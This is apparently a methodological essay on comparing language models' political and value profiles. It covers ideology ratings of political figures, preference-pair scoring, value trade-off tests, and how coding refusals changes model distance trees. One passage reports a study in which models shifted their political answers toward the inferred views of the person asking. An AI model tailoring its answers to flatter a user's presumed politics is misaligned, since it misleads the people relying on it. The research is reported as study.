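Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found the regional differences that are missing from the Smartvote results. They asked about people rather than policy, having 19 models describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model read its own description and judged how the writer seemed to feel about the person, from very negative to very positive. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published a later version of the paper in January 2026.

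GPT-4 labeled each person with political themes, using 61 tags such as equality, the free market, or a positive or negative view of the European Union. A value profile contains 61 numbers, one for each tag, and each number is the average rating of the people with that tag. Every model has a separate profile for each language.

Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. They gave relatively low ratings to people tagged with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Western models rated these people relatively highly. Buyl and colleagues also compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models preferred were mostly leaders of the Soviet Union, North Korea, Russia and China.

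Region and language are hard to separate in these results. The American–Chinese comparison changes both, and the regional averages also partly mix them, because half of the profiles for models from Arab countries came from prompts in Arabic, compared with about one in eight for Western models. Buyl and colleagues found that the language of the prompt shifted the ratings in much the same way as the developer's region did. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) argues that geopolitical bias comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, and that the language of the prompt amplifies it.

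Models from the same region also differ when prompted in the same language. Among American models prompted in English, Google's was more favourable than xAI's to people associated with inclusion and sustainability. Meta's models were closer to Google's, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were closer to xAI's.

### Why region appears in one study and not the other

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they tested different models. The 66 models Barmettler tested came from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. His sample included no Russian models and none of the Arab models, which stood out most in the ratings of political figures. The studies can therefore disagree only about whether Chinese models differ from Western ones.

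The choice of people could explain that disagreement. Buyl and colleagues favoured occupations that are likely to be divisive. From a database of famous people, they kept every activist, diplomat and political scientist who met their basic criteria. Politicians also had to reach a modest level of popularity, and people in less political jobs a higher one. The resulting list includes dissidents and the leaders they oppose. The Chinese and American governments openly disagree about these people, whereas the Chinese government has no position to defend on a Swiss minimum wage.

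The choice of tags also affects the grouping. Buyl and colleagues adapted a scheme for coding party manifestos and added tags for views of China and Russia. Each tag counts as one of the 61 numbers, however few people have it. Suppose any two models differ by 0.02 on every tag, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that a Chinese and an American model differ by 0.5 on four tags about China and Russia. Two models from the same country are 0.02 apart on average. Two models from different countries are (57 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.5) / 61, or about 0.05, apart. A tree would give each country its own branch. Without those four tags, every pair would be 0.02 apart and the tree would no longer separate the countries.

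These numbers are invented, but Buyl and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can do the real calculation. It would compare Chinese and Western models in English only, then leave out the China and Russia tags and everyone known mainly for supporting or opposing those governments. If the models still split by region on the remaining people, such as trade unionists and environmentalists, the two studies' findings would conflict on how far the models' politics differ. If the split vanished, both findings could be correct for the questions each study used.

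The reverse test would add questions about Taiwan, sanctions and press freedom to Smartvote and put the longer survey to the same models in German. A split on the new questions alone would also point to the choice of items. If no such split appeared, the format might be responsible, since a model's free writing about a dissident can reveal attitudes that a four-point scale misses. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* combines a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes with a measure of how favourably models treat world leaders, so it is practical to use both kinds of question in one study.

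### Rewording an item and replacing it

One reply to worries about question choice is that wording may change a model's score but has little effect on its position relative to other models. Barmettler himself cites *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) for this point. The study used three online political tests: the Political Compass (62 items), SapplyValues (46) and 8Values (70). In one experiment, seven models took the tests with ten different introductions, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "How do you feel about the following proposition". Differences between models accounted for 90% to 98% of the variation in scores, and the choice of introduction for less than 2%.

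Sakhawat and colleagues varied only the sentence that introduces each item, because rewording the items of a standardised test can change what it measures. Their seven models included the only one of the study's 33 that landed on the economic right, and an outlier increases the share of variation that comes from differences between models. The scores sum up dozens of answers, so changes on single items can cancel out, and a tree that compares models item by item might be less stable. Within these limits, anyone with a fixed question set probably need not worry much about how each item is introduced.

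Rewording an item may change the measured disagreement between two models on that proposal, and averaging over several wordings makes the measurement more reliable. Replacing the item with one about another proposal means that the distance between the models includes their disagreement on that proposal instead. Two models may agree about a minimum wage in all ten wordings and still disagree about nuclear power, so stable results under rewording don't show whether the results would hold with other questions.

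The study by Sakhawat and colleagues also shows the effect of replacing one test with another, since 26 models took all three tests. On economic questions, they report correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between the tests. The averages they list for the 26 models give lower correlations, about 0.71 between the Political Compass and 8Values and 0.53 between the Political Compass and SapplyValues. The tests still partly agree on which models are further left economically.

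The agreement between tests can disappear on questions of authority. The social scale of the Political Compass, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, had a correlation of only 0.03 with the authority scale of SapplyValues, but 0.72 with that test's scale for cultural progressivism. Grok 4 and GPT-5 are 0.3 points apart on the Political Compass scale, where the 26 models span 8.4 points, but 6.1 points apart on the SapplyValues authority scale, where the models span 6.6. Grok 4 is far more libertarian than every other model on the SapplyValues scale, and the other 25 are within 2.6 points of one another. Grouping the models by the Political Compass scale would therefore put Grok 4 close to GPT-5, while grouping them by the SapplyValues scale would leave Grok 4 on its own.

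Changing the questions may also change which model features seem to matter. Sakhawat and colleagues found closed models more culturally progressive than open ones on SapplyValues, although their significance test overstates the certainty of this difference because it counts repeated runs of the same model as separate observations. Barmettler found no such gap on Smartvote. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used the German voting-advice survey Wahl-O-Mat and found that larger models leaned more strongly towards left-wing parties. Peng, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, compared models topic by topic and found that neither size nor openness was a strong predictor. The studies also tested different models, so the questions may not account for all of these differences.

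Some changes to a prompt leave every item intact but are not neutral rewordings. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to adopt a moral outlook before answering the Political Compass items. When the outlook endorsed respect for authority rather than rejecting it, the models scored an average of 6.8 points closer to the authoritarian end of the social scale. That shift is about four-fifths of the 8.4 points that separated the 26 models in the study by Sakhawat and colleagues.

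A hint about who is asking can also change a model's answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models shifted to the right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. This shift was eight times as large as the leftward shift for a progressive Democrat, and models that started further left tended to move further. Such a hint could bring the models closer together and remove groups that a neutral prompt would show, even with the same questions.

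## Preference pairs and value trade-offs

Another way to compare models is to ask each one repeatedly which of two outcomes it prefers. A statistical method then uses these choices to give every outcome a score, and the scores form the model's value profile. The outcomes can be states of the world, such as a national carbon tax, or values that conflict within a single request, such as honesty and tact.

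### From choices to scores

The simplest method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives outcome i a score sᵢ and predicts how often a language model will choose i over j from the difference between their scores:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

The difference sᵢ − sⱼ is the logarithm of the odds that the model prefers i to j, so equal scores mean an even chance, and odds multiply along a chain of outcomes. Suppose model A prefers a kayak to $10 two times out of three (odds of 2 to 1), and a 10% fall in global poverty to a kayak four times out of five (4 to 1). It should then prefer the fall in poverty to $10 at 8 to 1, or 89% of the time. If the real figure is 70%, no three scores fit all the choices, and the program finds the closest fit.

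| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty falls by 10% | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| You receive a kayak | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| You receive $10 | −0.92 | −0.46 |

Predictions depend only on the differences between a model's scores. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) points out that adding 5 to every score would change no prediction. Researchers therefore usually shift each model's scores to average zero. They can then compare two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 if one list of scores is a positive multiple of the other and −1 if it is a negative multiple. For lists that average zero, this equals the correlation.

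Models A and B have a similarity of 1, although B chooses the fall in poverty over the $10 only 74% of the time. Cosine similarity ignores how strong a model's preferences are overall. A researcher who wants strength to count can use the straight-line distance between the lists instead.

The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, gives each outcome two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It treats the appeal of an outcome as varying from one question to the next around its mean:

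P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which maps 0 to 50% and 1 to 84%. If two means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the language model chooses the outcome with the higher mean 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, the share falls to 64%. Researchers usually compare language models by their lists of means.

### Convergence in *Utility Engineering*

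Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstonian scores to the choices of 23 models among 500 outcomes. They described two outcomes in each question and told the model to reply only "A" or "B". They put the outcomes in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. There were too many possible pairs (124,750) to ask about them all, so after each round a program picked new pairs of outcomes that had similar scores and few comparisons so far.

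They compiled the list of outcomes themselves and printed twenty as examples. Twelve happen to "you", such as receiving a horse, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or spending an hour on an essay about Hume. The other eight are events in the world, including a US carbon tax, a devastating asteroid impact and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar scores, and that this held across different model lines. They measured capability by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They call this trend utility convergence and suspect that training on overlapping data causes it.

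Noise could produce part of the trend. Random error in two lists lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(rₐ × r_b)

where rₐ and r_b are the shares of the variation in each list that are not noise. If two weak models have identical values but half the variation in their scores is noise, their scores will correlate at 0.5. With 5% noise, they would correlate at 0.95. Mazeika and colleagues themselves found that the larger models contradicted themselves less, with circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) in under 1% of the triples tested. Some of the convergence may therefore come from stronger models answering more consistently, without any change in what they value.

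The list of outcomes also affects how similar the models look. Suppose two models both give the asteroid a score of −3 and the fall in poverty a score of 3. One gives a carbon tax 0.5 and a rise in interest rates −0.5, and the other gives them the opposite scores. Each model would choose its preferred policy 73% of the time. Their similarity is 0.95 over all four outcomes but −1 over the two policies alone. A list with many outcomes that almost anyone would welcome or dread will make all competent models look alike.

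Mazeika and colleagues did test a more contested list of 150 US policy proposals, and most of the models again lay close together. But their map also included more than thirty politicians and party averages, whose answers Llama 3.3 simulated. These additions help set the map's scale, as the Swiss politicians do on the Smartvote map, so differences between models may look small beside the gap between Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump.

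A tree built from the 500 outcomes would probably put the most capable models on one branch, whoever made them, and join the weaker ones to it one by one. It could give little evidence about whether closed models group by developer, because the only closed models on the list are three from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from xAI.

### An option to have no preference

The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or relabelled the options. None of these variations let the models answer that the two outcomes were equally good.

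Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, added a "no preference" option and retested the most widely quoted finding. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle and on a four-point scale without it. They asked about every pair in both directions and repeated each comparison three times. GPT-4o answered "no preference" every time on the five-point scale but favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale.

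This result concerns one model and one finding. Khan and colleagues did not test convergence, and most models may well prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid even when they can call the two equal. The result also doesn't settle which answer reflects the model's values. Mazeika and colleagues expected GPT-4o to deny any preference if asked outright, and they see the forced choices as evidence of a bias that such denials hide. "No preference" is also the answer a developer would train a model to give about human lives. Testing the two interpretations would require observing what the model does when nobody mentions the comparison, for example when it divides a relief budget between countries.

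A slight preference for one country can explain an exchange rate of ten to one between lives in two countries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the score of N lives in a country with the curve a × ln(N) + b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). When a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, a is small. With a = 0.2, a gap of 0.46 between the two values of b gives a rate of ten to one. For equal numbers of lives, the same gap could mean that the model chooses one country 68% of the time.

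Forced choices can also inflate the distance between models. If one model in the policy example scored the carbon tax 0.1 and the interest-rate rise −0.1, and the other model's scores were reversed, each would choose its preferred policy only 55% of the time. The two models would give the same answer 49.5% of the time, while either model would repeat its own answer 50.5% of the time. Their similarity on these two outcomes would still be −1, the lowest possible.

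The problem is worse if the researcher records only each model's most likely answer, because a 51–49 split then counts as a firm preference. The order of the options can also add false differences. When they had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and they average over both orders so that it counts as an even split. With only one order, the two models would have appeared to disagree on most of the pairs where neither clearly preferred an option. Averaging does not fully solve the problem, since Khan and colleagues also used both directions and still found unequal scores.

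Offering a neutral option also creates differences between models. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing 16 values. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral. When the same values conflicted in concrete dilemmas, Llama models mostly picked a side, while some small Mistral models almost never did. A tree that counted neutral responses as answers could separate these Llama and Mistral models by how often they pick a side, even if they would rank the values the same way.

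Mahajan and colleagues also found evidence that forced answers to abstract questions contain a lot of noise. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the ranking from forced comparisons of abstract values correlated at about 0.2 with the ranking from forced choices in the dilemmas. When they let the model answer neutrally in the abstract comparisons and ranked the values only from its other answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. But when they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell close to zero or below for many models, because too few clear choices were left to rank the values.

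### Requests that set two values against each other

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, built value trade-offs into ordinary requests. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a pool of 3,307 values and had three models write a user's question for each pair that could only be answered by balancing the two values. The same models then rewrote each question twice, once to lean heavily towards each value. In one request, a user about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

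Twelve models answered the questions: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each question and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible answers, from extreme opposition to the value (0) to extreme support (6), and then matched every reply to one of them. The disagreement on a question is the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores on one value or the other, whichever is larger. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 43,960 questions with a disagreement of at least 1.5, so this set describes the models only on questions where they differ.

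The gap in scores needed to meet that threshold depends on how the models split. If the five Claude models share one score and the other seven models share another, a gap of just over 3 points is enough. If Grok alone differs, the gap has to be about 5.5, which in whole numbers means 6, the largest possible. Because Anthropic and OpenAI have five models each, a question that separates either company from everyone else gets into the set much more easily than one that separates Google or xAI.

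To compare developers, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Opus name the values that each reply expressed more distinctively than the others, and sorted these values into 26 categories. Replies from Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, those from OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and technical excellence, and those from Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth. The companies did not differ clearly on business effectiveness, personal growth and social equity, though one model's replies could express business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as another's. A tree of the models would probably show developer groups if it were built from the first group of categories, but probably not if it were built from the second.

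The scoring may have exaggerated the differences between these groups. Claude matched the replies to the scale using a prompt that labeled each reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Those names could have biased the scores toward each model's reputation, such as Claude being principled or Grok being blunt. Repeating the scoring with the names hidden and a grader from another company would show how much this affected the results.

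### How well value rankings predict other answers

A researcher who signs as Tim turned these scores into value profiles in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He treated each of the 43,960 questions as a contest between its two values and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model for each language model, with an extra term for questions that leaned towards one side. Each profile contains 3,302 scores, one for each value in the questions.

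Tim tested the profiles by fitting them to 90% of the questions and predicting the winning value in the other 10%, over 50 random splits. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. These figures may overstate accuracy, since two versions of the same question can fall on opposite sides of the split. The low accuracy for the three OpenAI models also affects a tree, because if their scores are mostly noise, they will correlate weakly with every other model and join late, as if they had unusual values.

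Tim then tried longer conversations using Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI agent questions a model and another grades the transcript. He tested twenty pairs of values on four models whose rankings had predicted well, choosing pairs on which he expected clear preferences. Grok 4, for example, scored 3.69 on "dramatic craft" and −3.41 on "narrative restraint", while GPT-4.1 mini scored 1.71 and −0.02. Within each model, the rankings predicted the preferred value better than chance. A tree depends on predicting which of two models will favour a value more strongly. This is harder, and the rankings did it for only some pairs of models.

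The rankings of Claude and Grok were negatively correlated. A difference in willingness to comply might explain this, but noise can't, because it pulls correlations towards zero. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of the requests in this set. They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 were the models that most often disagreed with nearly all the others. In Tim's example, Claude declined to explain how police recover deleted files and scored 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing". This would presumably count as a win for legal justice, although Claude did little to support it. If many contests have results like this, the two profiles partly reflect how often each model helps.

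Tim also rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values. This generally didn't change whether the model refused, though he wrote only ten of the requests himself and Claude generated the rest.

### A pool of values taken from Claude

The 3,307 values come from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the values that Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations during one week of February 2025. Claude models supplied and named the values, wrote about two-thirds of the trade-off questions and graded all the replies.

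A vocabulary drawn from one company's models may have many words for what those models do and few for what others do. Huang and colleagues' pool, for example, has separate labels for the autonomy of patients, learners and teams. If Grok and Gemini differ in a kind of irreverence that Claude never shows, the pool may have no label for it, and no question will be designed to test it. Zhang and colleagues drew labels from the pool at random, without weighting them by how often they occurred. Three-quarters of the labels occurred less than 0.04% of the time, yet each had the same chance of selection as "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of conversations. A theme with 200 labels would appear in about 17,600 of the 150,000 random pairs, and one with five labels in about 450.

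Zhang and colleagues' results do not support the simplest version of this worry. Using the same threshold, they found strong disagreement among the five Claude models on 20,790 questions and among the five OpenAI models on 26,295. If the pool captured only Claude's distinctions, the Claude count should have been higher. However, the OpenAI sample mixed reasoning models with ordinary ones and included two "mini" versions, so its members may really differ more, and a more neutral pool might have shown an even larger gap. The study included only one model each from Google and xAI, so it can't show how finely the pool would separate each company's models.

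The pool is also broader than its origin suggests. Claude often echoes the values of the people it talks to, and the list includes some that Anthropic would not want, such as "amorality". Huang and colleagues found a counterpart for each of Schwartz's values, but they warn that their results may not generalise to other AI systems. A direct check would be to apply their method to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, generate trade-off questions from the resulting values and see whether the same developer groups appear.

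### Choices for the designer

To build a tree that groups models by their politics, the designer can leave outcomes such as asteroids and gifts of kayaks off the list. If the list has to be broad, the designer can calculate similarity separately for the outcomes that divide people and for those that nearly everyone ranks alike, which will show which outcomes make the models in a group similar.

If models can answer "no preference", the designer can count that answer as half a win for each outcome, so two equally valued outcomes get the same score. Dropping neutral answers, as Mahajan and colleagues did, keeps only the firmer preferences but leaves some models with almost no data. Either way, readers need to know how often each model was neutral. If a group of models appears only with forced choices, it may reflect preferences that the models would not express if they could answer neutrally.

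Every source of values has some slant. The 16 values in *Mind the Gap* come from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, so they reflect those two developers' concerns. Combining lists drawn from several companies' models, with an equal number of questions from each list, would at least keep one company's vocabulary from shaping most of the questions.

Detecting smaller differences in preference requires more comparisons per outcome. For evenly matched outcomes, the standard error of a Bradley–Terry score is roughly 2/√n after n comparisons. Tim's data contain about 27 comparisons per value, which gives a standard error of about 0.38 for one score and 0.54 for the difference between two. A model that holds two values equally could easily appear to prefer one by 63 to 37. With 400 comparisons per value, the standard error for one score falls to 0.1.

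A shorter list makes such numbers practical. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used 144 scenarios on a single theme and compared all 10,296 pairs. Choosing pairs adaptively reduces the number of questions needed for a longer list, but each model may then answer different pairs, so a researcher can't simply count the choices on which two models differ. Before comparing profiles, a researcher can check how well each one predicts choices left out of the fit. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) required 85% accuracy on such choices. Of the five models for which Tim's accuracy figures appear here, only Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would meet this threshold.

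## Questions that some models refuse to answer

A model told to answer yes or no will sometimes decline to take a side, return an empty reply, or write several paragraphs that a program can't reduce to either answer. The researcher then has to decide what to enter in the model's value profile. This decision, called refusal coding, can determine which models are grouped on the same branch.

### Three codings of the same answers

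Suppose three models, P, Q and S, receive the same ten yes/no questions. P and Q refuse the same eight and give opposite answers to the other two. S answers all ten and agrees with P on those two.

| Items | P | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight items | refuses | refuses | answers |
| Two items | yes | no | yes |

The researcher could treat refusal as a third answer alongside yes and no. P and Q then match on eight items and differ on two, so their distance is 0.2, while P and S are 0.8 apart. Another option is to compare each pair of models only on the items that both answered, which leaves two items for P and Q and the same two for P and S. P and Q disagree on both items, so their distance is 1.0, while P and S agree on both, so their distance is 0. The researcher could also code a refusal as 0.5, the midpoint between no and yes. P and Q are again 0.2 apart, and P and S are 0.4 apart because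 they differ by 0.5 on eight of the ten items.

| Pair | Refusal as a third answer | Refused items dropped | Refusal as the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| P–Q | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| P–S | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Q–S | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Dropping the refused items puts P on a branch with S. The other two codings put P with Q.

If refusal counts as a third answer, this tree mainly shows which models decline the same questions. Dropping refused items shows which models hold the same views when they do answer, though here this rests on only two items. Scoring refusals at the midpoint treats a model that refuses as undecided. That may be accurate for a model that finds merit on both sides, but a model trained to stay out of politics could still lean clearly one way when it gives advice. Midpoint scoring also counts two refusals as perfect agreement, which is why it pairs P with Q.

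### How far the coding can move a distance

For any two models, let b be the share of items that both refuse, e the share that only one of them refuses, and D the share of disagreements among the items that both answer. The distances for yes/no items are then:

- refusal as a third answer: e + (1 − b − e) × D
- refused items dropped: D
- refusal as the midpoint: e/2 + (1 − b − e) × D

Switching from one coding of refusals to another changes the distance between two models by at most b + e, the share of items that at least one of them refuses. If that share is 2%, the coding can matter only for branches that are about 0.02 apart. For P and Q the share is 80%, and switching changes the distance by the full 0.8.

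*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) had few missing answers. The study put 225 short scenarios to 20 models, 30 or 50 times each. Every scenario offered two defensible actions, and the choices placed each model on two scales, one from sacred to secular values and one from obedience to emancipation. In English, 1.79% of the 148,500 replies were unusable. Only 51 of these were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were blank or unreadable.

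Didenko and colleagues left these replies out of their main analysis. In an alternative version, they filled the gaps with the most common answer. Their results are rankings of the models rather than trees, with separate rankings for each theme and for each role that a scenario gave the model, such as adviser or agent. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. Filling the gaps changed W by at most 0.0051. They also report 48 versions of the analysis, which varied choices such as how to average the replies and whether to keep scenarios with fewer than five usable ones. Across these versions, the result that varied most ranged from 0.716 to 0.741.

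The test of filled gaps was weaker than it sounds, because the alternative version filled only 1,518 of the 2,658 unusable replies. The remaining 1,140 match the 38 cases in which a model gave no usable reply to a scenario in any of its 30 runs (38 × 30 = 1,140). Didenko and colleagues could apparently fill a gap only when the same model had answered the same scenario in another run. The scenarios that a model never answered, where a coding rule would matter most, stayed empty.

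### Refusals in the Swiss study

Refusals were much more common in parts of the Swiss study. Barmettler put the Smartvote survey to 72 models and excluded four that refused more than 25% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 83.6%, QVQ-72B 53.7%, o1-preview 32.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 25.4%. He also dropped a duplicate entry and one with only eight answers, which left 66 models. Two of the four models excluded for refusals are Google's, so a tree of the remaining models could not show whether Google's flagship groups with its other models.

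Barmettler scored missing answers from the models he kept as 50, halfway between "rather no" and "rather yes". Because his agreement score uses squared differences, a refusal lowers agreement on that question by 25 points out of 100 when the other model gives a firm yes or no, and by about 6 points when it answers "rather yes" or "rather no". A model that refused a quarter of the questions could therefore lose about 6 points of overall agreement with a model that answered them all firmly. That is a large loss in this sample, where the average pair of flagship models is only 7.7 points short of full agreement. The effect would be small for models that refused few questions.

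Barmettler repeated the analysis with refusals set to 0, 25, 75 and 100, and the models as a whole still stood apart from the centre of parliament. This supports his claim about their shared position but does not test the much smaller distances between individual models.

The refusal rate on the referendum questions depended on the language and on how much text accompanied each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German questions with the short summary, but 13% with the booklet's full text, which includes the arguments on both sides. With the short summary in Romansh, it refused 54%. Grok refused more often with the longer texts, declining 22–27% of the German questions and 50–73% of the French ones. It refused under 9% in every other setting.

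A tree based on refusals would therefore set Gemini apart if the researcher used short German summaries, and Grok if they used long French texts. Such a group describes the models in one setting and may disappear when the language or the amount of background changes.

Some replies may have been recorded as refusals even though the model didn't refuse to answer. Barmettler's program searched each reply for "yes" or "no" in the right language and recorded ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies as refused. A long booklet may prompt a long answer, so part of the increase in Grok's recorded refusals could come from replies that discussed the proposal at length. Reading a sample of these replies would show whether that happened.

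The way refusals are coded affects how far Mistral's Romansh votes are from Grok's. Mistral refused 42% of these questions and voted yes on 82% of those it answered. If each refusal counted as a No, its yes share would fall to about 48%. Grok's yes share is 13%, so the two models must disagree on at least about 35% of the proposals under this coding, compared with more than half when refusals are left out.

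### Distances based on few shared items

Researchers who drop refused items pair by pair often use the Gower distance, which the statistician John Gower published in 1971:

distance = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

As before, d₁ is the disagreement on the first item, though it can now be anywhere between 0 and 1. The weight w₁ is 1 if both models answered the item and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the average disagreement over the items both models answered, but this average doesn't show how many such items there were.

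In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) showed how this can distort a comparison. They had six language models answer two American surveys in the role of people with given traits, such as age and sex. They then divided the distance from real respondents to the nearest generated respondent by the distance from real respondents to the nearest other real respondent. They call this ratio the respondent coverage gap. A value of 1 would mean that the generated respondents cover the human population as well as a second human sample would.

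Generated respondents rarely skip questions, but real people left 6.0% of answers missing in the American National Election Studies and 1.1% in the World Values Survey. Two people therefore share fewer answered questions than a person and a generated respondent do. A distance averaged over fewer questions varies more by chance, and the smallest of many such distances tends to be too small. This makes people look closer to one another than they are and inflates the coverage gap.

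To measure this effect, Kumagae and Kaneko deleted answers from the generated respondents so that their missing answers matched those of randomly chosen people. The coverage gap fell by 0.03 to 0.05 on the election survey and by at most 0.014 on the World Values Survey. All six models still did worse than a simple statistical baseline, so the main conclusion held, but the order of the models changed slightly. On the election survey, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from the second-largest coverage gap to the fourth-largest.

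Kumagae and Kaneko did not compare models with one another, but a tree has the same weakness, because the program starts by joining the closest pair. Suppose two models would disagree on 30% of a very large set of items. If only two items have answers from both models, there is a 49% chance that the models agree on both and appear identical. With ten such items the chance is about 3%, and with twenty it is below 0.1%. The distance of 0 between P and S is therefore weak evidence that they hold the same values.

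A model that answers very few questions can also make two models that disagree look closer than they are. Suppose models A and C give the same answer to two questions and opposite answers to eight, so they are 0.8 apart. Model T answers only the two questions on which A and C agree, and gives the same answers, so its distance from both is 0. Average linkage might join T to A first. C would then join them at 0.4, the mean of 0 and 0.8, and the tree would show A and C at half their real distance. Kumagae and Kaneko avoided the equivalent problem by removing everyone who gave valid answers to fewer than 10 of the 100 questions.

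### Removing a question for every model

Another rule is to keep only the questions that every model answered. All distances then use the same questions, which makes them easier to compare, but one model that refuses many questions can remove them for every other model. In the example, this rule leaves the two questions that P and Q answered, and adding a fourth model that refused both would leave none.

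*People Are Not Just Their Countries* compared ten models or model settings on 53 questions from the European Social Survey, asking each question 20 times. It excluded the eight questions that at least one model had left unanswered, most of which concerned controversial topics or specific institutions. Excluding unanswered questions therefore tends to remove the ones on which models might differ most.

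The scores in this study measure how well each model's answers match those of European respondents, from 0 to 1. Removing the eight questions lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.607 to 0.581 and that of Mistral Medium 3.5 at high reasoning effort from 0.614 to 0.584. The three Claude models' scores changed by no more than 0.004. The ranking stayed almost the same, but the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 grew from 0.139 to 0.164. The study doesn't report distances between models, which could have changed more or less than the scores did.

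Removing the eight questions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of declined or invalid answers from 19.5% to 7.4%, so many of its missing answers were to those questions. The rate for Mistral Medium 3.5 at high effort barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. Its missing answers were spread over the whole survey, which would fit a problem with the answer format better than refusals on certain topics.

### Refusals as a sign of family

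Refusals may be worth keeping in the comparison because developers train models to decline certain requests, so models with the same training may decline the same things. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) traced all 76 modified models it tested to the right base family by comparing how harmful and harmless prompts affected each model's internal activity. This is a different measure from which survey questions a model declines.

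The missing answers in GYROval also suggest a link between models. Of the 38 cases in which a model never gave a usable reply, 33 came from three models of the Russian company Yandex, with 11 each. Two of these, Alice AI and YandexGPT, made identical choices in every scenario they answered, so their answers alone would have placed them together. The missing answers are more informative for the third, YandexGPT-Lite, because its choices differ from those of the other two.

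In the European Social Survey questions, refusal rates varied widely within companies.

| Developer | Share of replies that were refusals or invalid |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8.5%, 19.5%, 20.8% |
| OpenAI | 4.6%, 12.2% |
| Mistral | 0.8%, 9.5%, 11.2% |
| DeepSeek | 1.2%, 1.7% |

If refusal counts as a third answer, two models must be at least as far apart as the difference between their refusal rates. Claude Opus 4.7 (20.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (8.5%) would be at least 0.12 apart even if they never contradicted each other. DeepSeek V4 (1.2%) and Mistral Large (0.8%) could be almost any distance apart, depending on their answers. Differences in refusal rates alone could therefore separate Anthropic's models in a tree, as neutral answers to preference questions can.

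Didenko and colleagues warn against treating refusals as evidence of a model's values, since refusals partly reflect regulation and safety policy, which differ between countries. If two companies have their models decline all questions about elections because of local laws, the shared refusals show that the companies face similar rules, but they show little about what either model would recommend to someone deciding how to vote.

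Refusals still matter. A hospital replacing its model needs to know both whether the new one will answer the same questions and whether it will give the same advice. A single distance between the two models that combines refusals and advice can't show which has changed.

### Separate trees for refusals and answers

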